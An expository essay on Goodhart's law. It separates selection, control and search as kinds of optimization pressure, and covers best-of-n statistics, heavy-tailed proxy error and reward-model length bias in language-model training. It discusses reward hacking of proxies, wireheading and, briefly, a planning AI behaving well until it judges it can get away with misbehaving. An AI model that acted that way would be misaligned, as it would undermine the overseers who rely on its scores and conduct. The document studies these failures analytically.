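# What "optimization pressure" means in Goodhart arguments: selection, control and search

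## Proxies, goals and the optimizers that act on them

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. It goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart wrote of "pressure" placed on a statistical regularity "for control purposes", as quoted in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The shorter version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities.

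Goodhart's law has become a standard argument about artificial intelligence. Engineers can rarely write down what they want from a system, so they train it on something they can measure, and the worry is that with enough optimization the system will score well on the measure without doing what they want. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of this effect depends on how much optimization power is applied to the measure, and that AI supplies more of that power. People usually call this power "optimization pressure", but they use that single term for different processes: picking the best of many candidates, steering by feedback, planning, and training a neural network.

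The *goal*, or true value, is what the designer or chooser wants, written V in formulas. A *proxy*, written U, is the measurable stand-in that somebody optimizes in place of the goal. For example, Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that we care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but measure step count. An *optimizer* is any process that makes high values of some measure more likely than they would otherwise be. It need not have a mind. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer, and so is a recruiter who sorts applications by exam grade.

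Proxies fail in more than one way. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types, which Garrabrant had first laid out in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using height and basketball:

- In *regressional* failure, choosing on the proxy also means choosing on the proxy's error, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6′3″.
- In *extremal* failure, optimization reaches extreme values at which the old relationship no longer holds: Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
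- In *causal* failure, somebody intervenes on the proxy in a way that does not carry through to the goal, as when a person who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- In *adversarial* failure, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

### Policies, rewards and training

A *policy* is a rule that turns situations into actions. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and one possible policy is "on below 70°F, otherwise off". For a chatbot, the policy is a neural network, the situation is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole answer. The network assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the system draws one at random according to those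 probabilities.

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and *gradient descent* is the usual way to set them. The trainer chooses a formula for how badly the network does on some data. A computer works out, for every parameter, how a slight change would affect that error, then nudges all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Then it repeats the step, many thousands of times. In symbols,

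$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η for the size of the step.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe machine learning in general as minimizing an objective over parameters. They warn against the common inference that the finished network therefore satisfies the objective. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before reaching the minimum. So even a perfect objective would leave some gap between what the trainer specified and what the trained network does.

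*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. Lambert's thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many episodes training makes the rewarded actions more probable until the thermostat follows a sensible rule. With a language model, the trainer samples answers, scores them, and uses gradient steps to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

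The difficulty is where the scores come from. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so trainers commonly use a *reward model*, a second network that learns to score answers from human comparisons. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

$$P(\text{judge prefers answer 1}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

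fits the judges' picks as well as possible, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting score is a proxy for the judges' opinion, which is itself a proxy for what users need. Lambert describes it as at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use.

### One proxy, three optimizers

Answer length is a convenient example of a proxy because hardly anyone wants length for its own sake. Longer answers often contain more steps and evidence, so length carries some information about quality, and anyone can count words. Suppose three people rely on length.

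The first is an editor with ten drafts of the same article, who keeps the longest. Suppose length and quality are jointly normal across drafts, with a correlation of 0.5. The longest of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in length and about 0.77 above the mean in quality, which is half the gain in quality from choosing the best draft. This shortfall is regressional. Some drafts are long because the writer had a lot to say and others because the writer quoted at length, and the longest draft is probably long for both reasons. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, explains the same effect with an auction in which an item is worth $10 to every bidder and the bids scatter evenly around $10, so the winner has probably overbid. With ten thousand drafts, the longest might be one in which somebody pasted the same chapter twice, which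 would be an extremal failure.

The second person is a manager with one writer and no pile of drafts. The writer's articles average 600 words and the target is 1,000. Each week the manager rewrites the brief and checks the new average, until it reaches 1,000. The writer used to write more when there was more to report. Asking for 1,000 words changes only the length. The writer adds words without knowing any more than before, so the failure is causal. How bad it is depends on what the manager asks for. Asking for two more interviews might have raised both length and quality, since reporting contributes to both. Once every article runs to 1,000 words, length also no longer helps the manager find the good ones, which is close to what Goodhart meant by a regularity that collapses.

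The third is a writer who knows that the client counts words. Before typing anything, this writer thinks of ways to reach the count (restate the question, define obvious terms, summarize each paragraph at its end), estimates how much effort each would take and picks the easiest. The failure is adversarial. This writer pads on purpose, whereas padding gets into the editor's longest draft by accident. Arbital reports that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which would weaken whatever connection line counts had with productivity.

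The editor, the manager and the planning writer all end up with long articles, and nobody could tell the three cases apart by word count. The editor chooses from drafts that existed before anyone measured them, without changing them. This is called selection. The manager changes what one writer produces, step by step, which is called control. The planning writer composes the article around the measure from the start.

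A remedy that works in one of these cases may not work in the others. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping a proxy secret from the people it is used to judge, at least when they are no cleverer than the person judging. Secrecy would stop the planning writer, but it would not help the editor, because the people who wrote the drafts had never heard of the count. It would do little for the manager, because the brief lengthens the articles whether or not the writer knows why.

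The editor, the manager and the client can each apply "more pressure", but the effects differ. If the editor collects twenty drafts instead of ten, the longest will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean in length and 0.93 above it in quality, which is an improvement on the result with ten. If the manager raises the target to 2,000 words and keeps the same brief, the manager gets more filler. If the client doubles the fee per word, the writer has a reason to invent better padding.

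### Length in trained language models

Length affects reward models' scores, but not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. A reward model unaffected by length would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without padding. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answers were unpadded, but strongly favoured them when they were padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

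Reinforcement learning can turn such a bias into a large change in behaviour. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A modified reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the same benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the added length was probably unnecessary.

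Developers have tried to counter this. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes reward models that favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Checking for the bias before training often failed to prevent it, so the developers monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever they saw the model lengthening its answers to exploit the bias. They were following the same loop as the manager, but correcting the proxy.

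A simpler fix is to penalize length, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. The researchers trained a small language model with a penalty on every token. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and held steady on multiple-choice questions. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. The paper describes the pressure as redirected from one feature of the answers to another correlated with it.

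It is unclear which of the three people this kind of training resembles. The trainer favours the higher-scoring answers in a sample, much as the editor does. But each round of training also changes the source of the next sample, as the manager's brief does. A capable enough policy might also plan for the score, as the third writer plans for the count.

### What "more pressure" leaves out

General statements about pressure often ignore these differences. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure, and that the gap comes from the proxy, not from the optimizer's intent. In the editor's case, going from ten drafts to twenty does widen the gap between length and quality, from 0.77 to 0.93 standard deviations, but quality also rises, so a widening gap does not necessarily mean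 harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more careful claim that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

Writers also disagree about what "optimization pressure" measures. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical treatment of badly specified rewards, it is a parameter for how loosely the designer constrains an agent's capabilities. Lowering the pressure in this sense means tightening those constraints, not collecting fewer drafts or setting a lower target.

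Neth graphs the picture behind many of these arguments, in which the proxy keeps rising with "optimization power" while true value rises and then falls. A small example of his shows how much the curve depends on things other than the proxy, such as the starting point. The goal is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and the proxy counts only happiness. Limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither good can go below zero. Maximizing the proxy always gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with three units of each good, worth 6 in total, but a slight gain for someone who started with two of each, worth 4.

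Neth's general results concern that end point. They hold whatever route the optimizer takes, and he notes that claims about the short run would need stronger assumptions about the process. The editor, the manager and the writer differ in the short run, which is also where anyone deciding when to stop has to work. What do we need to know about an optimizer to predict the effect of more pressure?

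## Selection and control as two kinds of optimization

Optimizers differ in whether they can try an option and then put it back. The editor can read a draft and return it to the pile, but the manager cannot test a brief on the writer and then undo the writer's having seen it. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019) used differences of this sort to distinguish selection from control, and several later essays on AI risk draw on that distinction.

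Demski was replying to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper about trained networks that might become optimizers themselves. The paper counted a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective it represents. Demski objected that this definition leaves out powerful systems that reach their targets without searching.

His standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly makes a random change to a candidate solution and scores the result, accepting fewer changes that worsen the score as it goes. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to adjust its course until it hits or misses.

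| | Selection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| What it can try | Any option, given enough time | One path |
| Feedback | A score for each option it tries | Partial readings on the way, and one final result |
| Effect of earlier choices | None on the remaining options | Each step changes which steps are possible next, and how good they are |
| What counts | The final output | Every step |
| The alternatives | Explicit candidates | Counterfactuals, such as flights the missile never made |

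The row on alternatives matters for measuring optimization pressure. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed gauging an optimizer by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. With a selector, we can inspect that space, as when the editor compares the longest draft with one picked at random. With a controller, Demski points out, somebody has to invent the comparison and may also have to guess the target. Suppose a room settles at 10°C with its heater off and at 30°C with the heater always on, and a thermostat holds it at 20°C. Neither of the following baselines is the correct one for measuring what the thermostat does. Compared with no heating, it has raised the temperature by ten degrees. Compared with a heater that switches at random and runs half the time, it has only removed the swings around the same average temperature.

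### From bottle cap to chess program

Demski puts a bottle cap at the bottom of a series. It keeps water in a bottle, perhaps very well, but it has no sensors and no means of acting. The thermostat comes above it, because it senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a device could conceivably make the right corrections without storing one. A plant is like a very complicated version of that device. It copes with many different conditions, though no part of it holds a description of the result.

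A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski supposes that it still computes its steering from formulas, without comparing alternative flight paths, though he is not sure about actual missiles. A chess program acts as a controller in the game, because every move it plays is final, but it chooses each move by examining many possible moves and scoring each one separately.

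Of these five, only the chess program clearly meets the criterion in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere earlier in the series. He also expects the dangers to differ. A system that plans could behave well until it judged that it could get away with misbehaving, while a plant-like system might do serious damage in other ways.

One of the paper's authors defended the narrower rule in the discussion under Demski's essay. The author argued that a system that searches will still choose something that scores well on its objective when given a very unfamiliar input, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had little confidence in this argument, since a controller might also behave consistently across a wide range of situations. The author also conceded that behaviour causes the damage, and that the team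 had not managed to find a definition based on behaviour alone.

The chess program is a case of selection inside control, but the nesting can also go the other way. Engineers often find a controller by selection, for example by training a robot's control network on many simulated runs. A good search algorithm is also a controller in one respect, because each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered, so the choice of what to evaluate next matters. Some algorithms model which regions of the search space look promising, and a few plan their next tests inside that model.

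Whether the chess program is a selector or a controller therefore depends on which loop we consider, and so does the measure of its success. It does well as a selector if it finds moves that its own evaluation rates highly, and as a controller if it wins. A program that overrates its queen could search more deeply and find positions with higher scores without winning more games.

### The search for a criterion

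Demski had no formal definition to offer. He tried several and found trouble with each.

Feedback quality is related to the distinction between selection and control but doesn't define it. When testing even one option is impractical, a search becomes pure control, because it can only produce a single option and try to make it good. But selection can also work with imperfect feedback. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small sample of the data, and a chess program can only estimate how good a move is, yet Demski counts both as selection. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

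One commenter thought this account got things backwards by treating control as a poor substitute for search. If a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 102°F, there is no point in trying out heating schedules, because none will beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm. On this view, people search when they haven't worked out how their actions affect the result. Demski agreed with most of this but pointed to chess, where search is at its most useful even though the players know the rules completely.

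In Demski's view, a problem can count as control even if no choice changes the value of later ones. The example is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, and playing one has no effect on any of them. Demski still regards this as control because the gambler keeps every win and loss. If one machine pays $1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, a gambler who splits a hundred plays evenly to learn which is better wins $50 on average, $10 less than the better machine alone would have paid. If the hundred plays were free tests before one real bet, the even split would cost nothing.

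The slot machine example suggests a distinction between offline and online optimization, which Demski considers the best of his candidates. In offline optimization only the end result counts, so a training run can produce rubbish for a million steps if the final network is good, while in online optimization every result along the way counts. Few people would run gradient descent on a live website, since it can make a network much worse for a while before making it better. Reinforcement learning grew out of the online problem, but developers often use it offline to produce a policy for later use. Demski thinks this mismatch explains some of the confusion between selection and control.

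Natural selection is a problem for the definition. Demski considers it obviously selection, even though it has no final output and every organism along the way has to actually survive. Two commenters concluded from much the same facts that it isn't selection. One of them noted that evolution cannot go back and cannot reach most of its search space. Demski's essay offers no way to settle the disagreement except his sense of which cases belong together.

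His last proposal treats selection and control as ways of describing a system rather than as kinds of system. Describing a system as selection means describing how it generates and scores options internally, while describing it as control means describing how well it does in its surroundings, whatever happens inside. Both descriptions can fit the same system. People who ask how a trained network will perform on new data are looking at the training algorithm from outside, as if it had only one attempt. People who look for beliefs and plans in a controller are looking at it from inside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar distinction between behavioural and mechanistic definitions of goal-directedness.

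A set of reader's notes, *Selection vs Control as distinguishing different types of “space of possibilities”*, applies the idea to the missile. The missile is always a controller as an object flying through the air, but it is also a selector with respect to its internal map if it searches that map for a route.

This ambiguity still causes disagreements. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a high-school student who wants to run a major company but is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and so first has to select among plans. A commenter replied that this is control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. Ngo is referring to the space of plans, any number of which the student can compare, while the commenter is referring to the space of careers the student could live through.

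### Other ways to divide the subject

In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, David Manheim (2019) placed gradient descent between selection and control. Gradient descent moves through a space from point to point, as a controller does, but he still counts it as selection in almost all applications. Elsewhere in the same series of posts, Manheim described selection and control as a continuum and added an extreme case, *direct solution*, which means computing the best option without trying any others. For example, calculus shows that the largest rectangular pen that 40 metres of fence can enclose is 10 metres by 10.

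Manheim used the making of a rocket to illustrate the whole range from direct solution through selection to control. Engineers start with equations simple enough to solve directly. Then they simulate many designs, build and test a few, and launch one, which has to steer itself. Trials get more expensive at each stage, and there are none in flight. The guidance system is close to direct solution again, because it has to compute each correction in time to use it, so the continuum is hard to draw as a single line. One commenter doubted that direct solution needed its own category and would have kept it under selection.

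John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) bases the distinction on where the options are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. They could put the rocks on a balance, discard any that outweigh the reference, and keep the heaviest of the rest, which is a search in the territory. They could also weigh every rock, enter the numbers in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there, which is a search in the map. Making a map takes work, but people can do it before they know what question they will ask, and can reuse the map for other questions. The map also adds sources of error, such as a scale that drifts or a label on the wrong rock.

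Wentworth thinks people usually mean this distinction when they talk about selection and control, and he classes searches in the territory as control. But his own example of weighing rocks on a balance is selection by Demski's features, because anyone with a balance can try every rock, weighing one leaves the others unchanged, and only the final choice counts. The same is true of the editor reading real drafts. Manheim objected that Wentworth had ignored the resources each trial uses, and that most optimization goes back and forth between model and world. Another commenter thought the difference was one of degree.

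Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) leaves search out of the definition altogether. For Flint, an optimizing system is one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)²:

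$$x \leftarrow x - 4\eta\, x(x^2 - 2).$$

With a step size η of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, the estimates run 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and on towards 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next step gives 1.2 and the climb resumes. (Flint allows any starting number the computer can store, which is too generous, since a negative one leads to −1.414.)

Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows back after losing a branch. He doesn't count a satellite, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit, or a bottle cap, because water molecules that get out have no tendency to go back in. Flint makes no general division between the thing that optimizes and the thing it acts on. He compares asking which part of a system does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

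A critical review of Flint's essay noted that mathematicians already call this concept an *attractor*, and that it is too broad. Global warming could feed on itself and so fit the definition, but its remedies have little in common with those for dangerous AI. The reviewer thought the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent reach its target in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Another critic observed that some optimizers do not proceed by steps. A program that solves an equation algebraically has no running estimate to disturb, so Manheim's direct solution also fits the definition awkwardly.

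Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, prefers the terms internal optimization, meaning search inside a system, and external optimization, meaning convergence in Flint's sense. He treated internal optimization as a subset of external. A commenter disagreed because a search that relies on a wrong model may not push anything in the world towards its target. Shimi answered that the search at least pushes the computer's memory towards a target state, though he was unsure whether anyone wanted that notion of optimization. It is probably not the right notion for Goodhart arguments, which are partly about searches that succeed within a wrong model.

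None of these proposals has become standard. *Defining optimization*, a page on the research group Dovetail's wiki, lists defining optimization as one of the group's core research problems and says people feel they "know it when they see it".

### Whether Goodhart's law applies to controllers

Flint defines a system's target as wherever the system tends to go, so the system can hardly miss it. But Goodhart's law needs a proxy and a separate goal to compare it with.

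Manheim assumed that controllers could have both, and examined the types of failure at each stage of the rocket's life, leaving out the adversarial type for simplicity. He judged regressional and extremal failures to be especially harmful in selection. For example, engineers who choose the route that uses the least fuel might pick a slingshot around the sun that passes close enough to kill the astronauts. He calls this failure regressional, which stretches the term, because the problem comes less from noise in the fuel figures than from a route unlike any that people normally fly. In his extremal example, which is more convincing, engineers keep reducing weight to save money until the structure has a weakness that shows up only in conditions nobody tested.

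He worried more about causal failure in control than in selection. If a rocket's own actions in flight change the conditions around it, its guidance system keeps steering by a model that no longer applies, and the rocket cannot start again as a designer can after a simulated rocket explodes. Selection can also fail causally when the tests alter the thing being tested. For example, enough trial launches might leave so much debris in space that later rockets collide with it.

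Causal failures can also happen under very little optimization pressure. Manheim gives the example of filling a cup with water. Filling it until it spills is an extremal failure. A causal failure would be moving the cup to catch more water and breaking it against a wall, which could happen while the cup is half empty.

Demski replied that he would tentatively reserve Goodhart's law for selection, with causal failure as a possible exception. A selector responds to an explicit score, which one can compare with what its designers wanted. People infer a controller's goal from where it steers, so there may be no separate proxy to compare with the goal. If the controller contains an explicit objective that conflicts with its makers' purpose, Demski would call that misspecification rather than Goodhart. He also could not see why a controller would contain an explicit objective unless it used the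 objective to search, in which case the law would apply to the search. Reinforcement learning did not fit this distinction neatly, because the controller does respond to a definite signal and can fail by *wireheading*, or taking over the signal itself. He called his argument "vague and fuzzy and only weakly endorsed".

In the exchange that followed, he partly withdrew this claim, writing that the failure types might apply to controllers after all, but in a more complicated way. In selection, the system can access the proxy but not the true value. Wireheading makes sense only if the system has some access to the true value and then cuts off that access.

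He was right to retreat, and his own thermostat example is a good reason. An ordinary thermostat stores an explicit target and does not search. Its proxy is the sensor reading, and the goal is a comfortable room. If somebody puts a lamp under the sensor, the room gets cold while the reading stays on target. The manager with one writer is a similar case. Demski's objection has more force for the plant, which follows no signal that anyone chose as a proxy.

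Limiting Goodhart's law to selection would also exclude monetary policy, the case it came from, because a central bank has only one economy and cannot rerun a year to compare policies.

John Maxwell, commenting on Manheim's post, doubted that categories like these were much use for prediction, because a particular technique may lack the flaws its category suggests and have others that nobody would have guessed. He proposed using the categories as "brainstorming tools" for finding flaws. Manheim had written that a long search is not in itself a sign of overoptimization. Maxwell asked how that was consistent with early stopping, which means ending a training run before the network fits its training data as closely as it could. Trainers do this because training for too long may make the network do worse on new data.

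Demski agreed that the abstractions were very limited and that people should use them mainly to raise concerns. But he defended a double standard. When a catastrophe is possible, a vague idea can justify worry but not a feeling of safety. Maxwell thought that some concerns are too vague even to justify worry. He imagined someone objecting to a biotechnology plan because nobody had shown it to be robust against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a machine-learning system. It is unclear what the objection would mean, and trying to answer it would waste the biologists' time.

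The reader's notes on “space of possibilities” suggest that one can be less vague by dropping the category names and listing the features one is relying on. In early stopping, for example, knowing that gradient descent counts as selection doesn't help a trainer decide when to end a run. The trainer needs to know that each step starts from the network the last one produced, so running longer changes the network itself, and needs to check how the current version does on data not used in training.

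## Choosing from a fixed pool and changing what the pool contains

Some processes that people call selection also change the material they work on, as each step of gradient descent does, while others do not. The editor leaves the ten drafts unchanged. A plant breeder sows seed from the tallest plants in a field, and the next crop can include plants taller than any in the first. Both choose by a proxy, but only the breeder can end up with something that did not exist at the start.

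### The best of n

Suppose each option has a true value V, and the proxy reports U = V + X, where X is error. For now, let V and X be independent and normally distributed, which makes U normal as well. The chooser draws n options and keeps the one with the highest U. In standard deviations above the mean, the winner's expected score is

$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

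where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. The integral runs over every score x at which one of the n draws could land while the other n − 1 fall below it.

The integral has no simple closed form, so people compute it numerically. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula that gives 3.24 for n = 1,000.

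A common shortcut is √(2 ln n), which is really an upper bound. To derive it, take any positive number s. The quantity e^(s·max) is one of the n terms e^(sU₁), …, e^(sUₙ), so it cannot exceed their sum. For standard normal draws each term averages e^(s²/2), so the average of e^(s·max) is at most n·e^(s²/2). Since e raised to an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, taking logarithms gives

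$$m_n \le \frac{\ln n}{s} + \frac{s}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The bound holds even if the draws are not independent, as Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, so it also covers ten similar drafts by one writer.

| Options (n) | Expected best score | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
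| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.44 |

The last two exact values come from DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, who advise against using √(2 ln n) as an estimate unless n is "fantastically large". They recommend the score that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n, which is accurate to two decimals when n is a billion. Still, √(2 ln n) grows at about the right rate. A thousandfold increase in options, from a million to a billion, adds about 1.2 standard deviations.

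### How much of the winning score is value

With normal distributions, the least improbable way to reach a total score u is the split between value v and error x that minimizes v²/σ_V² + x²/σ_X² subject to v + x = u. The minimum divides the total in proportion to the two variances, and the average works out the same way:

$$E[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

In the editor's case, length and quality had a correlation of 0.5, so the error has three times the variance of the quality, and on average a quarter of any surplus in the score is quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the longest of ten drafts scores 3.1 on average, made up of 0.77 quality and 2.3 error. The longest of a thousand scores 6.5, with 1.6 quality and 4.9 error, so choosing from the larger pile still gives a better draft on average.

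Those figures are averages. The longest of ten drafts is worse than an ordinary draft about one time in five.

### When harder selection stops paying

The constant one-quarter share depends on the normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens with other kinds of error. For selection, the paper keeps only the options that score at least t and examines how their average true value changes as t rises.

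If V and X are independent, an option of value v survives when its error is at least t − v. Among the survivors, the density of V is therefore proportional to

$$f_V(v)\cdot P(X \ge t-v),$$

where f_V is the density of V before selection. The result depends on how much an extra unit of value improves an option's chance of surviving.

If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 5, an option of value 0 needs an error of at least 5 to pass. An option of value 1 needs an error of only 4, which is about 110 times as likely, and this advantage grows at higher thresholds. If instead the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 4 is only about twice as likely as one above 5, and an error above 40 is only about 8% more likely than one above 41. At high thresholds, an extra unit of value then hardly affects an option's chance of passing, so the options that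 pass are close to a random sample with respect to value.

Kwa and his co-authors prove a theorem for each case. In the light-tailed case, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal error. If V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average value of the survivors grows without bound. In the heavy-tailed case, X is *subexponential*, which means the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does, so a large total nearly always comes from one large error. If V also has a tail lighter than the error's by somewhat more than a factor of t, the survivors' average value falls back to the average of the whole population.

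An exponential tail falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. If P(X > x) is proportional to e^(−cx) and V is normal, the average value of the selected options levels off at cσ_V² as selection becomes stricter.

In the table below, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The normal error is the editor's, with a standard deviation of 1.73. The heavy-tailed error is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Its standard deviation is 0.87, about half that of the normal error.

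| Share of options kept | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 0.03 |

Someone who tested both proxies by keeping the best tenth would prefer the heavy-tailed one, and would regret it when selecting harder.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the heavy-tailed result, in which selection merely does no better than picking at random. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on the value, because when the two are independent, P(X ≥ t − v) never falls as v rises.

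The light-tailed result can also fail when error depends on value. The paper gives an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 get normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options get none. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, but very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre options, because only they have error that can raise their scores. The paper gives the limit of the average value as 0, but it is actually 1, because mediocre options with V near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. Either way, the average value stops growing as scores rise, which is what the example is meant to show.

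To see which kind of error real proxies have, the researchers had Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal. The distribution of scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens was less clear but still compatible with light tails. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, so the results give some reassurance about the heavy-tailed failure. They give none about dependence between error and value, which the researchers think is probably present in practice. The paper also covers a related problem that heavy tails cause for KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a policy.

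### What a fixed pool leaves out

Selection from a fixed pool is a filter. *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics* defines a generic selection process as one that deletes whatever fails a criterion, so the output is a subset of the input. One of its examples is clearing out old emails.

A filter can return only what is in the pool, which limits both how much the chooser can gain and how badly the proxy can fail. Suppose a trick would earn a worthless answer a very high score, and the source produces the trick once in a million answers. A pool of a thousand answers then has about one chance in a thousand of containing it. Any errors the proxy makes on answers the source never produces would not affect the choice.

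Filtering a fixed pool repeatedly doesn't get around the limit. Arthur (2026) points out in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that when gravel falls through a series of mesh screens, each finer than the one above, the last screen alone would have let through the same stones. Similarly, an editor who starts with 1,024 drafts and discards the shorter half ten times ends up with the longest draft, which the editor could have picked by comparing all the drafts once.

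The best result improves only slowly as the pool grows. Arthur, a computer scientist, illustrates this with a thought experiment that the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous, in the form of a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. The target is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once per second would wait about 10²⁵ years for the whole phrase to come up at once. A billion random tries can be expected to find a target of about six letters, and a billion people with a billion tries each could find one of about twelve.

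The wait is far shorter if every correct letter stays in place while the other wheels keep spinning. By Arthur's formulas, the phrase then takes about a minute and a half, or about ten minutes if the letters must be matched in a fixed order. The speed comes from building each attempt on the last, not from having a population, since there is still only one lock.

### Price's two kinds of selection

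The evolutionary theorist George Price wanted a definition of selection broad enough to cover both the editor and the breeder. According to Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Price wrote around 1970 that nobody had extended genetic selection into a general theory of selection. His manuscript, *The Nature of Selection*, appeared in 1995, after his death.

Price's definition of selection starts with two sets whose members correspond. A member of the second set may be the same object as its counterpart in the first, contain part of it, or be a copy or descendant of it. Selection on some property occurs when the amounts in the second set depend non-randomly on that property in the first. The definition doesn't require improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, give the example of a wolverine hunting reindeer, which would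 still be selection if the wolverine killed the fastest animals.

Within this definition Price distinguished subset selection, in which the second set is part of the first, from Darwinian selection, in which offspring are new entities. Hodgson and Knudsen call the second kind *generative* selection, because Darwin wrote about both. The reindeer that survive the wolverine are a subset of the original herd, and any calves they have are new members. Subset selection uses up variation, so repeating it eventually leaves one member or none. Generative selection can continue indefinitely because imperfect copying and the mixing of parents' traits produce new variation.

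This distinction clears up part of the dispute over whether natural selection counts as selection in Demski's sense. Deaths in each generation filter a fixed set of animals, much as the editor filters drafts. Births then change the set, which the editor never does.

Price also gave an equation for the change in the average of any measured property z from one set to the next:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

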